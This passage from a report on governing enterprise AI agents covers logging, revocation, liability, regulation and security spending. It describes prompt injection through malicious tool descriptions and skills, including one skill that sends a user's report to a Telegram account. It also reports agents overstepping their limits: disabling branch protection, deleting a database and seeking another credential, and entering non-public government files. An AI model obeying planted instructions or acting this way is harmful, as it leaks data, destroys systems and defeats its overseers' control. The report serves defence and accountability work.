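Outside text also reaches an agent through its tools. Every connector comes with descriptions of what its tools do and how to use them. The harness gives these descriptions to the model, which has to follow them to use the tools. Skills consist largely of instructions. If a tool description or skill contains a malicious instruction, the company has itself installed a prompt injection. The injection can affect every task for which the agent loads that tool or skill, without the attacker having to send anything.

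Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents that take in outside text with web pages, which constantly load code from other sites. Browsers can tell where each script came from and confine what it may do. For agents, they argue, the origin of an instruction is hard to assess, and the means of confining its effects are missing or work only some of the time. Reviewing every agent tool by hand isn't realistic either. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

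A review at installation can also go out of date. OpenAI warns CISOs that integrations can change, or attackers can compromise them, after approval, and advises reviewing updates as well as new capabilities. A connector that was safe in March may have a new owner or new tool descriptions by June. On a public marketplace, Wu and colleagues found a skill containing an instruction to send a user's report to an outside Telegram account. Such an instruction can look ordinary among legitimate ones.

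A connector often holds a credential, so an attacker who compromises the connector may be able to use that credential directly, without fooling the model. The attackers who broke into Context.ai similarly used stolen tokens to get into Vercel. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not catch this, because the attack contains none. Willison describes an intermediate case, in which a software package's documentation tells developers to fetch a helper program before they run the tests, and the helper steals data. A coding agent that follows the documentation is doing its job, and Willison doubts that automatic checks on its actions could prevent the theft.

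### Few known attacks

Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models, and OpenAI lists it first among the attacks it tells CISOs to test for. Yet injections that hijacked an agent's goal made up less than 1% of the findings in Pluto Security's monitoring. Researchers discovered both EchoLeak and the Salesforce flaw; neither came to light through a company losing data. In September 2025, Willison, who has warned about injection for longer than almost anyone, told The Economist that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to it.

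Attacks may actually be rare. Criminals tend to use what already works, and a stolen token or a phishing email is simpler than a prompt injection tailored to a particular company's agent. Researchers have also found many of the flaws before criminals did, and suppliers have fixed them.

Poor detection would produce the same low count. A hijacked agent's log can look normal, and the user may get a good answer while the agent leaks data. Nobody has published how many real injections the monitoring tools miss, so it is hard to say how much this matters. A company can roughly estimate its own miss rate by planting harmless instructions in its mail and documents and counting how many its monitoring reports.

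Attackers have also had little time to build a business on these attacks, because many companies have only recently given agents access to mail and files together with a way to send things out. Willison predicted a security disaster involving coding agents for 2026 and wrote in August that he wanted to be proved wrong. Such attacks probably are rare for now, since large thefts of money tend to come to light even when the method doesn't. But the low counts are much weaker evidence that quiet theft of data is rare.

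## Seeing what an agent did, and stopping it

A company can count only the thefts and mistakes it can find in its records, and an agent's actions often appear there under somebody else's name. Suppose the support employee's agent runs under her login and opens 300 customer records one afternoon. The database logs her name, the time and the records, just as it would if she had opened them herself. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) calls the two cases "indistinguishable, in every downstream log".

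When an agent connects through OAuth, the receiving service can record which application used the token. But this doesn't help identify the agent if it works in an employee's browser or uses a personal access token, a key that a programmer creates for her own use.

AI agents used in software development commonly act under a person's identity. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries. Riley (2026) reports in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* that 53% said agent activity appears in their logs under a developer's identity or personal access token. Riley also writes that 40% "are unable" to reconstruct what an agent did. Pogorelec (2026) words this finding as "have been unable" in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*, which would include a company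 that failed once.

### Detection tools that watch for unusual behaviour

Many security tools learn what each account normally does and raise an alarm when it does something else. Zhang and Colby (2026) surveyed 100 CISOs for the venture capital firm a16z. Their report, *The New Security Agenda*, points out that an agent on an employee's device looks exactly like the employee, and Trent (2026) expands on this in a blog post that borrows the report's title. The resemblance weakens tools that look for unusual behavior, as well as those that watch laptops for signs of an attack or watch for sensitive files leaving the company.

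Suppose the employee normally opens 40 customer records a day. When her agent opens 300, the tool raises an alarm, and an analyst finds nothing wrong. After a few weeks of false alarms, either the tool treats 300 as normal for her account or the analyst has raised the threshold. A thief with her password can now copy 250 records a day without setting off the alarm.

Trent concludes that identity information, such as which agent session acted and with what permissions, becomes the only reliable signal. OpenAI is more optimistic and recommends combining several sources. The gateway that controls access can show what the agent attempted, the laptop's monitoring software can show the state of the machine, and the harness can often show why the agent acted and which credentials it used. Pluto Security needed harness logs to discover that an agent had switched off a project's branch protection.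 But a company usually has no such logs for an AI tool that an employee installed without approval.

### What a usable record must link

Even if every system keeps good logs, the company may not have a good record of the whole task. In the broken kettle example, the mail service records the employee's OAuth token, the customer database records a shared service account, and the payment system records an API key. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that the systems companies use to collect their logs store separate events and have no built-in way to represent how authority passed from a person to an agent and then to its tools. An investigator has to match the entries by time. If four copies of the support agent were running that minute, the service account doesn't show which one opened the customer's record.

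OpenAI tells companies to connect the person or system that started the work to the agent, the task, the action, any approval and the result. For the refund, that could look like this:

| Link | Entry for this refund | What an investigator can't tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | The support employee | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent | The support agent, third running copy | Which agent to stop |
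| Task | Prepare a refund for one order | Whether the action belonged to the job |
| Action | Submit a 40-dollar refund | What the agent attempted |
| Approval | The employee released it at 10:14 | Whether a person agreed to this payment |
| Effect | The payment system paid 40 dollars | Whether the attempt succeeded |

The last entry is easy to forget, but it separates an attempt that a control blocked from one that cost the company money.

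When agents hand work to other agents, it becomes harder to link each action to the original task. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent in the middle of the chain may drop or summarise that task, so the final action is no longer connected to it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, therefore requires every log entry to show which agent planned the action and which carried it out, details that are missing from an entry reading only "the agent decided X".

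The record also has to be trustworthy. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five conditions for a defensible audit, including the ability to recover an agent's actions, the ability to assign responsibility for them, and the integrity of the evidence. An agent that can write anywhere in the file system can change its own log, so the company should keep a copy where the agent can't reach it.

Surapani and colleagues cite the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Strata, in which only 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all environments. The rest may include companies that can do so in most of their environments, so the figure doesn't support the paper's inference that accountability may be absent in about three-quarters of deployments. Results were better on a narrower question in EMA's survey for Cequence. Mascellino reports that just over 46% of respondents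 couldn't easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's last 30 days.

### Why 84% can see and only 49% can audit

Illumio, which sells software that limits how far an intruder can move through a network, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

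Both can be true because the questions set different standards. A CISO may know that the refund agent uses the payment system every night, and even how many requests it makes, without being able to say who asked for a given refund. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* similarly distinguishes a reasonable sense of what is running, which is enough for routine management, from confidence that the company has identified every agent and can control it. The word "every" also makes the second question much harder. The two figures differ by 35 percentage points, so at least 35% of Illumio's respondents must have claimed visibility without a full audit.

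Even the 49% may be too high, since nobody can audit an agent they don't know about. IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which the vendor Token Security paid for. In the survey, 68% claimed strong visibility into agents and 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, so at least half of respondents must have reported both. Some may have found the agents because their visibility was good, but the discoveries still suggest caution about the word "every".

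Illumio also found that 70% of respondents now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. A company is counted if it has handed over even one such decision, so the figure doesn't measure how many approvals have been removed. Since only 49% can audit everything their agents do, at least 21% have removed a human check without having a full audit trail. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) also reports that 26% of respondents had seen an AI agent or tool connect to systems without security approval.

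### Ending the task and revoking the credentials

To stop an agent, an engineer has to end the running task and revoke the agent's credentials so that systems stop accepting them. OpenAI treats these as separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Suppose the refund agent starts approving claims it should reject. At 2:00 a.m. it puts 200 refunds in a queue, which will pay them at 3:00 using the queue's own credential. An engineer responds to an alert at 2:10.

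| Time | She only ends the task | She only revokes the payment key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:10 | The agent stops, but its key still works | The payment system refuses the key, but the agent keeps running |
| 2:20 | A scheduler starts a new copy with the same key | The agent keeps reading customer records and sending replies with its other credentials |
| 3:00 | The queue pays the 200 refunds while the new copy adds more | The queue pays the 200 refunds |

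An agent that loses one key may also look for another, as the PocketOS agent did when its own access failed.

If the engineer does both at 2:10, the queue still sends the payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with a message that a remote system has already accepted. The remote system can still carry out the work after the agent's process has ended, the cancellation has succeeded and the token has stopped working. The paper proposes that each system able to complete an action should refuse anything that depends on the withdrawn authority, and report what it had accepted before the block. If a system can't provide that evidence, the result counts as unknown, however much time has passed.

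In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in both runs where they only cancelled the task, and in one run where they only withdrew the authority centrally. It did not go through in two runs where they also blocked it at the receiving system. The block held in two more runs, one with a restart and one with a leftover process. The tests used no real outside services, so they support the design but don't show that payment companies offer such a block. For now, an engineer has to find and empty the queue herself.

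The agent may also have started other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal controls on agents, argues that revoking the first agent's credential can stop these too, because it invalidates every credential derived from it. That works only where systems check the chain of credentials. The queue in the example has its own credential, so the revocation wouldn't affect it.

An agent can keep its access long after its work has ended. In EMA's survey, companies had paused indefinitely or discontinued 30% of their agent pilots. Mascellino reports that many of these pilots had credentials and production access that nobody removed.

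### How fast companies can revoke access

Of the 306 executives in Okta's survey, 26% said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, and 5%, or about 15 people, said they couldn't identify or stop one. Okta also says 55% can revoke access "within hours", but doesn't make clear whether this includes the 26%. The rest, who need longer or gave some other answer, make up about 40% if it does and about 14% if it doesn't.

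Among the companies that rated themselves most advanced, half could revoke access within minutes. Okta presents this as a benefit of maturity, but its top rating included automated access controls by definition, and the other half still couldn't revoke access that quickly. Perhaps the software acts immediately, but people take hours to decide to use it.

EMA asked a harder question, which covered detecting the problem as well as containing it, and got similar answers. About 32% said that, with automation, they could spot and stop an agent's out-of-scope action in minutes, and 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work.

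Palo Alto Networks' respondents took much longer, averaging 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, API keys and similar secrets, and 60% of organisations needed manual work to revoke access for non-human identities. These figures cover more than agents, and replacing a key takes longer than cancelling it. But even cancelling a credential can be slow, according to Pogorelec, because other services may depend on it. Revoking the account that the refund and delivery agents share would stop both, and an engineer may reasonably hesitate to do that on a Sunday night.

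Credentials that expire quickly reduce the need for anyone to act. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes tokens that last about five minutes, after which the agent has to request a new one. Revoking access then means refusing that request. An agent that makes a call every three seconds could still make up to 100 calls before its token expired. Alternatively, systems can check a token with a central service each time an agent uses it. This slows every call slightly, but according to the paper, the delay is acceptable in most cases.

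### 18,000 calls in 15 hours

At the same rate of one call every three seconds, an agent that ran for 15 hours would make

15 × 3,600 / 3 = 18,000 calls.

The 15 hours is the average time to detect and respond to an insider incident. It comes from a survey of 600 CISOs by the security vendor Trellix, described in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026). The three seconds is an assumption, and the calculation illustrates the mismatch in speed; it is not an estimate of a typical incident.

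Most incidents involving agents wouldn't last that long. The average covers all insider incidents, and people caused most of those. Many agents finish their task and stop within minutes. Others stop when a token expires or when they reach a spending limit or a cap on requests. If a fault breaks something customers use, they will complain well before the fifteenth hour. Long-running incidents are more likely to be quiet ones, such as an agent copying a few records at a time without causing an error.

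The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm. Most of the 18,000 might be harmless searches, while the PocketOS agent needed only one request to delete a database. Cutting the response time to ten minutes would reduce the total to 200 calls, which would greatly limit a slow leak of customer data. But preventing damage from a single destructive request requires a block or a delay, like the one Railway added.

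### Limits on watching

Companies often can't or shouldn't record everything, even though it would make investigations easier. In Trellix's survey, 46% of CISOs named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other barrier. When an agent works under an employee's login, a detailed record of what it does also covers her working day. Giving the agent its own identity partly solves this, because the company can then watch the agent closely without recording everything she does herself, though her requests to the agent would still be in the log.

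The volume of logs is another difficulty. An agent that makes a call every three seconds around the clock produces 28,800 entries a day, and 200 such agents produce nearly 6 million. If each entry includes the text the agent read, storage becomes expensive. Oxford Economics surveyed CISOs in nine countries in mid-2025, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that 76% named high storage costs as a barrier to sharing data between departments. The question wasn't about agents, but agent logs add to those costs. Deleting logs early saves money but may remove the only entry that links two systems. A theft discovered after three months is hard to trace if the harness logs are kept for only 30 days.

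The logs can also become a target. If the harness saves every tool result, an agent that opens the payroll file copies salaries into the log, where anyone with access can read them. OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of decisions, and to minimise or redact sensitive content. For example, the log could record that the agent read message 4471 and then requested a refund. An investigator with the right permissions could open that message in the mailbox and look for planted instructions. But if somebody has deleted the message by then, the log alone won't explain why the agent requested the refund.

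## Who answers when an agent causes damage

Good logs can show what an agent did and who started it, but they don't determine who is responsible for the result. Suppose the refund agent works through a backlog of complaints overnight and pays 200 claims it should have rejected, at 40 dollars each, so the company loses 8,000 dollars. The company bought the agent from a vendor that built it on another firm's model, so five parties might have prevented or reduced the loss.

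| Party | What they control | When the loss is largely their doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support employee | The request, and any refund she releases herself | She told the agent to clear the backlog and skip the usual checks |
| Head of customer support | Whether the company uses the agent, and for what | The agent had approval to pay refunds with nobody checking |
| CISO | Permissions, monitoring and revocation | The payment key had no daily limit, or nobody could cancel it in time |
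| Agent's vendor | The harness, connectors and default settings | An update switched off the approval step |
| Model's developer | The model's training and its resistance to planted text | The model obeyed instructions hidden in the complaints |

Several rows can apply to the same incident. If planted text fooled the model and the key had no daily limit, the model's weakness caused the incident and the company's settings determined how much it cost. The employee may not be involved, because an overnight run can start on a schedule that the head of customer support approved months earlier.

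A company may also struggle to prove to a supplier that an agent caused the damage, because the cause can be hard to establish even internally. In a survey by Arkose, which sells fraud prevention, only 26% of respondents were very confident they could definitively prove whether an AI agent had caused a security or fraud incident, according to Black Hat MEA's *AI agent incidents*.

### What contracts leave with the customer

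The company bears the loss first, and can recover from its suppliers only what the contracts and the law allow. Australia's financial regulator examined AI use at a selection of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. It found "limited evidence of specific provisions" in their supplier contracts on audit rights, model updates, incident notification and changes to data handling (APRA, 2026).

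Without notice of model updates, the refund company may not learn that the model changed the week before the bad refunds. Without audit rights, it may be unable to examine the vendor's records. If the vendor doesn't have to report incidents, the company may never hear that another customer had the same fault in March. APRA reviewed large institutions with plenty of lawyers, so smaller companies probably have weaker contract terms.

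Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes for damage. If the cap is one year's fees, say $20,000, and the agent causes a $500,000 loss, the company must cover the other $480,000 even if the vendor admits fault. The company may also have no contract with the model's developer.

A contract between a company and its vendor doesn't bind outsiders. Pogorelec reports that in June 2026, an agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on an Australian government Medicare statistics portal. It is not believed to have reached personal medical information, but an organisation whose files are accessed this way can still pursue a claim against whoever ran the agent.

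### Why the 95% figure overstates the problem

In Trellix's survey of 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees, 95% linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident at their company in the past 12 months. An insider incident involves someone or something the company has already trusted with access.

Yet among the 587 companies that reported an insider incident, AI and other autonomous systems accounted for only 28% of incidents on average. Employees and other trusted users accounted for the rest, with 43% from careless or accidental actions and 29% from deliberate abuse.

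The two results are compatible because a company needs only one linked incident in a year to count towards the 95%. Suppose every incident independently had a 28% chance of involving an AI system. The chance that a company with nine incidents had at least one of these would be

1 − (1 − 0.28)^9 ≈ 95%.

This shows that a modest share of incidents can produce a headline figure near 100%. It isn't an estimate of how many incidents real companies had, because they differ in how much they use agents. As Pogorelec points out, the 95% figure also doesn't measure how many incidents were serious.

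Nearly 98% of Trellix's respondents had at least one incident, while only 33% of the clients PwC surveyed for *Insider risk* (2026) reported one in the past year. Trellix gives 15 hours to detect and respond, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* gives an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, based on research by DTEX, which sells insider-risk software. The samples and questions differ, but gaps this wide suggest that Trellix's respondents counted many small incidents.

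Who answers for the damage also depends on how companies define insider risk. In Trellix's survey, 78% of respondents included agents and machine identities in their definition, but only 19% in DTEX's survey classed agents as equivalent to human insiders. It is also unclear how to classify a case like the Vercel breach. One CISO might blame the employee who gave an AI tool so much access, while another might blame the tool.

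Still, 28% is a lot for software that many companies adopted only recently. If the figure is roughly right, agents already deserve a substantial part of the attention companies give to insiders, though not most of it.

### More accountability, and more worry

In the same survey, 92% of CISOs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown this year, 69% worried about their own liability, and 74% said their board didn't clearly understand the risk. Of the 650 CISOs Splunk surveyed, 78% worried about their liability for security incidents. A year earlier the share was just over half, according to Turner. Splunk asked about security incidents in general and Trellix about insider incidents, so neither figure measures worry about agents alone.

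Few of the American CISOs in Okta's survey felt fully aligned with their boards. CISOs have an obvious reason to blame the board, but APRA, a regulator, found a similar problem from outside. Many boards at the firms it examined lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI and relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries.

### The case against SolarWinds' security chief

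A case that did not involve AI agents contributed a good deal to CISOs' fear of personal liability. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, over statements about the company's security and over its disclosures after attackers breached its Orion product in 2020. It was the SEC's first formal action against a CISO, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

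The court threw out much of the case. Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that the judge rejected the SEC's argument that the rules on internal accounting controls also cover cybersecurity controls. The fraud claims over a public "Security Statement" survived because the SEC had alleged enough to suggest that Brown promoted the statement and intentionally or recklessly made misleading claims in it.

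Those allegations never went to trial. On 20 November 2025, the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", which means it can't bring the same claims again. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* notes that the SEC had earlier indicated it would go to trial, and that its new enforcement director personally signed the dismissal. Future SEC leaders could therefore treat another CISO more harshly.

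The best-known criminal case was also about honesty. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of covering up a data breach. Neither case establishes that a security chief is personally liable just because an attack succeeded or a control failed.

This makes a false assurance about agents riskier for a CISO than an honest failure. A CISO who publicly states that the company's agents have only the access they need, when internal reviews show otherwise, could face allegations like those against Brown.

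The fear of paying a penalty for an agent's mistake is therefore somewhat exaggerated, but it isn't foolish. Brown spent more than two years as a defendant, and as part of the dismissal, he and SolarWinds agreed not to seek their legal fees. A CISO can also lose a job without breaking any law. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that, with no clear owner for AI risk, CISOs could take the blame for incidents they can't prevent.

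Fear of liability can make security worse. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders worried that the SEC's approach would discourage CISOs from documenting weaknesses. But when a CISO writes a dated note saying that the refund agent's key needs a daily limit, the company learns about the problem, and the note is probably the CISO's best protection if the company ignores the advice.

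### What financial regulators expect

Financial regulators have gone further than most in saying who must answer for an AI system. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, in real time and under stress.

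The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for defined parts of a firm's business, and they must be able to show they took reasonable steps. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* stresses that managers have never had to do everything themselves. A bank's head of payments wouldn't need to inspect each refund an agent issues, but would need evidence that they understood what the agent could do and oversaw it properly.

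The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that no senior manager has a prescribed responsibility for AI under the regime, so each firm has to decide which manager answers for an agent. One agent could also fall under several managers' duties. For example, if it handles both insurance claims and complaints, the managers of both areas may have to answer for it.

The UK seems unlikely to replace this model soon. In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), which its board had commissioned. No respondent wanted to change the accountability model, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). But the review recommends that the FCA clarify how the regime applies when decisions are spread across systems. If three agents each contribute part of a bad lending decision, it is much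 harder to say which manager should have taken which reasonable step.

Lawyers have wanted more detail. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including on governance and accountability. David Rundle of the law firm BCLP said they did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). That was six days before the FCA published its page on agents, which is more specific about who is responsible but, according to Albu, still leaves firms to work out the controls.

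The FCA also wants firms to prepare for their customers' agents. A bank that receives a payment instruction from a customer's agent should know what the customer consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider what liability it takes on by accepting the instruction.

In a letter dated 30 April 2026, Australia's APRA told firms to establish "ownership and accountability across the AI lifecycle", from design to decommissioning, and to keep people involved in high-risk decisions. APRA addressed its detailed observations to chief risk officers, chief technology officers and CISOs. It isn't proposing additional requirements for now, but says it will take enforcement action where appropriate if firms fail to control the risks.

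Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that both the UK regime and APRA expect "a named person accountable for AI outcomes". That is close to right for the UK, but APRA doesn't ask for a named person in its letter. Nandakumara may have been thinking of Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, a separate law that puts duties on individual executives.

### Whether insurance would pay

Insurance could cover some of the loss, depending largely on how the policy describes the event. A policy that pays for "unauthorised access" is well suited to a stolen password but poorly suited to the refund agent, because the company gave the agent the key and the payment system accepted every request. If a stranger had manipulated the agent by email, the company could argue more convincingly that an attack took place, but it would need logs showing the planted text.

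Before the agent goes live, a CISO can ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers mistakes the agent makes without being attacked, whether it excludes AI, and whether it covers damage to other organisations. Personal liability needs a separate check. Directors' and officers' insurance can pay a CISO's legal costs, but only if the policy counts the CISO as an insured person.

### Who should own the risk

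Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be accountable for the outcome, while the CISO should be responsible for what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly the company can stop it. If nobody names an owner, security becomes responsible by default. This view suits Illumio, which sells the kind of controls Nandakumara assigns to the CISO. But the view also closely matches Deloitte's advice, and PA Consulting says banks already govern complex models this way.

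The main argument for making the department that uses an agent answer for its damage is about incentives. The head of customer support benefits from faster refunds and can judge how many wrong payments that speed is worth. A CISO who owned the outcome would be blamed for every bad refund and get little credit for the good ones, so the CISO's safest choice would be to refuse to approve the agent.

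But the head of customer support has the opposite incentive, and may not know whether a token opens one mailbox or all of them. If the agent shares a service account with finance, a mistake in customer support can expose another department's data. The security team is better placed to see such connections. Many companies are already giving it more of the work, and 78% of the CISOs in Splunk's survey had created dedicated security teams for AI agents. These teams shouldn't necessarily own the business result, but their existence makes it easy for everyone else to assume that they do.

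Dividing responsibility between the CISO and the business leader seems right, as long as the CISO has the authority to match. A CISO who is accountable for stopping the agent must be able to switch it off at any hour, even if the head of customer support objects. If the CISO asks for a daily limit of 1,000 dollars on refunds and the business leader overrules it, the business leader should sign for that decision. If the agent then wrongly refunds 8,000 dollars in a day, the business leader should answer for the 7,000 above the proposed limit.

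## How the worries change what companies buy

A CISO who may have to answer for an agent can influence what the company buys before anything goes wrong. The company first decides whether to buy an agent or give more work to one it already has, then decides what to buy to control it. Fear should reduce spending on agents and increase spending on controls, so a combined total for "AI spending" is a poor measure of fear.

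### Whether to buy the agent

In a survey for Apono, which sells access controls for people and agents, 98% of security leaders said security and data concerns had affected agent projects (Mitchell, 2026, *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*). Moderate slowdowns or additional scrutiny were reported by 77%, and significant delays or reduced scope by 21%. A research firm questioned 250 senior cybersecurity professionals in December 2025, at organisations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

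Apono's chief executive, Rom Carmel, concludes that "CISOs are pressing the brakes". That seems fair for the 21%. The 77% is harder to interpret because a single extra meeting counts as additional scrutiny, and most companies would hold one before connecting any new software to their payment system. All 250 respondents also agreed that attacks on agents' workflows would do more damage than traditional cyberattacks, so that question probably doesn't measure much.

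Trent reports that in a16z's survey of 100 CISOs, security was slowing AI adoption in 63% of cases. The 35-point gap between this figure and Apono's total is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on a16z's figure is about 9 points. The most likely explanation is the wording, because extra scrutiny that causes no delay counts towards Apono's total but shouldn't count as slowing adoption. The surveys would agree if 35 of Apono's 77 points were only extra reviews and the rest were real slowdowns. The a16z survey also covered AI in general, included only companies with more than 1,000 employees, and came about ten months later, when security reviews of agents may have become more routine.

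A third survey, Okta's *Survey* (2026), reports that 69% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. The research firm AlphaSights ran it for Okta in January 2026. The result is close to a16z's, so roughly two-thirds is a better estimate than 98% for the share of companies where security concerns slow adoption, though all three sponsors benefit if readers think security is holding agents back.

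In its report summary, Okta calls data leakage and over-privileged access the top "barriers" to adoption, cited by 83% and 80% of respondents. In the body of the report, these are the shares who named each as a security "concern", which is a weaker claim. At least 14% of respondents must have named data leakage without saying that security concerns were slowing adoption, so it was hardly a barrier for them. Many buyers evidently worry about leaks and buy anyway. In Okta's survey, 86% called agent workflows "very important" or "mission-critical" to their strategy, and in the a16z survey, 55% of companies already had agent integrations or MCP servers in production.

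Some delays would have happened even without security fears. Forrester (2025), a research firm, predicted in October that companies would put off a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027 because they couldn't show that it paid off. Fewer than a third of decision-makers could tie AI's value to their company's financial growth. If a finance director delays the refund agent because its return is unproven while the security team is still reviewing it, the CISO may sincerely report that security delayed the project.

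### What to buy to control agents

Of the 100 CISOs a16z surveyed, 45% planned to buy or upgrade security for internal AI agents within 12 months, compared with 42% for offensive security (testing one's own defences by attacking them) and 38% for AI governance. These percentages are too close to rank with a sample this small. Upgrades include paying more for a product the company already has.

Trent reports that 44% of respondents look first to their existing platform and 21% to an AI-native vendor, a newer company that built its product around AI. Startups mostly win customers by filling a gap that the existing supplier can't, and customers usually run the new product alongside the old one. For the refund agent, the company would probably first ask the supplier that manages its employees' logins whether it can manage agents too.

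The venture capital firm a16z invests in this market, so it gains if companies buy more security. In October 2026, its *Patch or Die* (de la Garza and Lackey, 2026) told the companies in its portfolio to consider doubling the share of technology spending that goes to security, which it put at roughly 10% for the average enterprise. A week later a16z published the survey. Stephenie Zhang, who co-wrote the survey, then co-wrote *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), which sets out six "generational opportunities" in security. The survey's finding that companies prefer existing suppliers is more believable than its findings on buying plans, because it runs against the interests of a firm that backs startups.

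Other surveys differ on whether startups will lead. Felicis, another venture capital firm, asked where security for AI would come from, and startups ranked first. BCG found the reverse for security tools with AI built in, with the leading AI labs first, large security platforms close behind and startups far back. The surveys asked different questions, and a CISO can expect a startup to invent the best product but still buy from Microsoft. Axios' *Cybersecurity's new race* (2026) describes startups pressing older security companies to adapt. Some companies are also moving away from building their own tools. In a related piece, Dell's technology chief, John Roese, told Axios that Dell had switched to a "buy-first" approach.

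Many buyers in the a16z survey sign short contracts while they continue to compare products. Some categories have up to 43 vendors, and a buyer can't easily tell which will survive. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects several kinds of AI security product to become features of bigger platforms (Zorz, 2026, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*). If a company signs a three-year contract at $100,000 a year and its existing supplier adds the same function for free after the first year, the company gets very little for the remaining $200,000.

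So far, companies' worries don't match what they have bought. *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with general tools they already had, then with features from AI and cloud providers, then with controls they had built themselves, and least often with products made specifically for AI security. Dedicated controls were least common for agents' identities, the data that flows through agents as they work, and the software that connects models to tools, even though the first two were the worries respondents named most often.

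An existing tool may protect an agent well, so the lack of a dedicated one doesn't prove neglect. But BCG also found that only 23% of companies had monitored or logged their agents' activity, and fewer than 20% had adopted tools to detect prompt injection.

### New priorities in flat budgets

IANS, a research and advisory firm, and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 500 American security executives for their 2026 budget report. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 69% named AI as a focus for additional spending, more than named anything else. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that about seven in ten called AI their top priority, but respondents could choose several areas, so the 69% includes people who had a different top priority.

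The fullest account, *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026), shows that budgets grew 5% on average but median growth was zero, with 45% of respondents reporting a flat budget and another 10% a cut. A minority of companies, especially those backed by venture capital, pulled up the average by increasing their budgets a lot.

The expectations in a16z's survey look optimistic beside these figures. Zhang and Colby report that 87% of their CISOs expect security spending to rise. In the IANS survey, 64% expected a bigger budget in 2027, but only 45% had got one in 2026. BCG's results were closer to a16z's, with more than 80% of respondents continuing to increase budgets into 2027. BCG puts spending growth for 2025 at 12%. The samples differ in country and company size, which could explain some of the gap. IANS also has less to gain from high figures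 than an investor like a16z does, and it asked about actual budget changes as well as expectations.

Companies with flat security budgets can still buy new products if they cut other security spending. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* forecasts that security budgets will grow about 2.5% a year for three years, while the share for agent-related products more than triples to 15%. A budget of 100 would grow to about 107.7, with about 16.2 going to agent products and 91.5 to everything else. Everything else must now get more than 95, because the agents' share is below 5%, so that spending would have to shrink. If the forecast is right, much of the money for controlling agents will come from spending on older security products.

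Some of the money may never appear in the CISO's budget. In the IANS survey, 38% of organisations paid for AI through their IT, data or innovation budgets, and only 24% tracked it separately within security. "AI" here also covers both software that uses AI to catch intruders and software that limits the company's own agents. A company could spend its whole increase on the first kind and add no limits to the refund agent.

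### What buyers ask of agent vendors

A company can also get better controls by demanding them from the vendor that sells the agent. Buyers' demands largely follow from the ways agents cause harm:

| Demand | What it would mean for the refund agent | Evidence that buyers want it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow permissions | Its key can look up a charge but can't issue a refund | The benefit Okta's buyers ranked highest on average |
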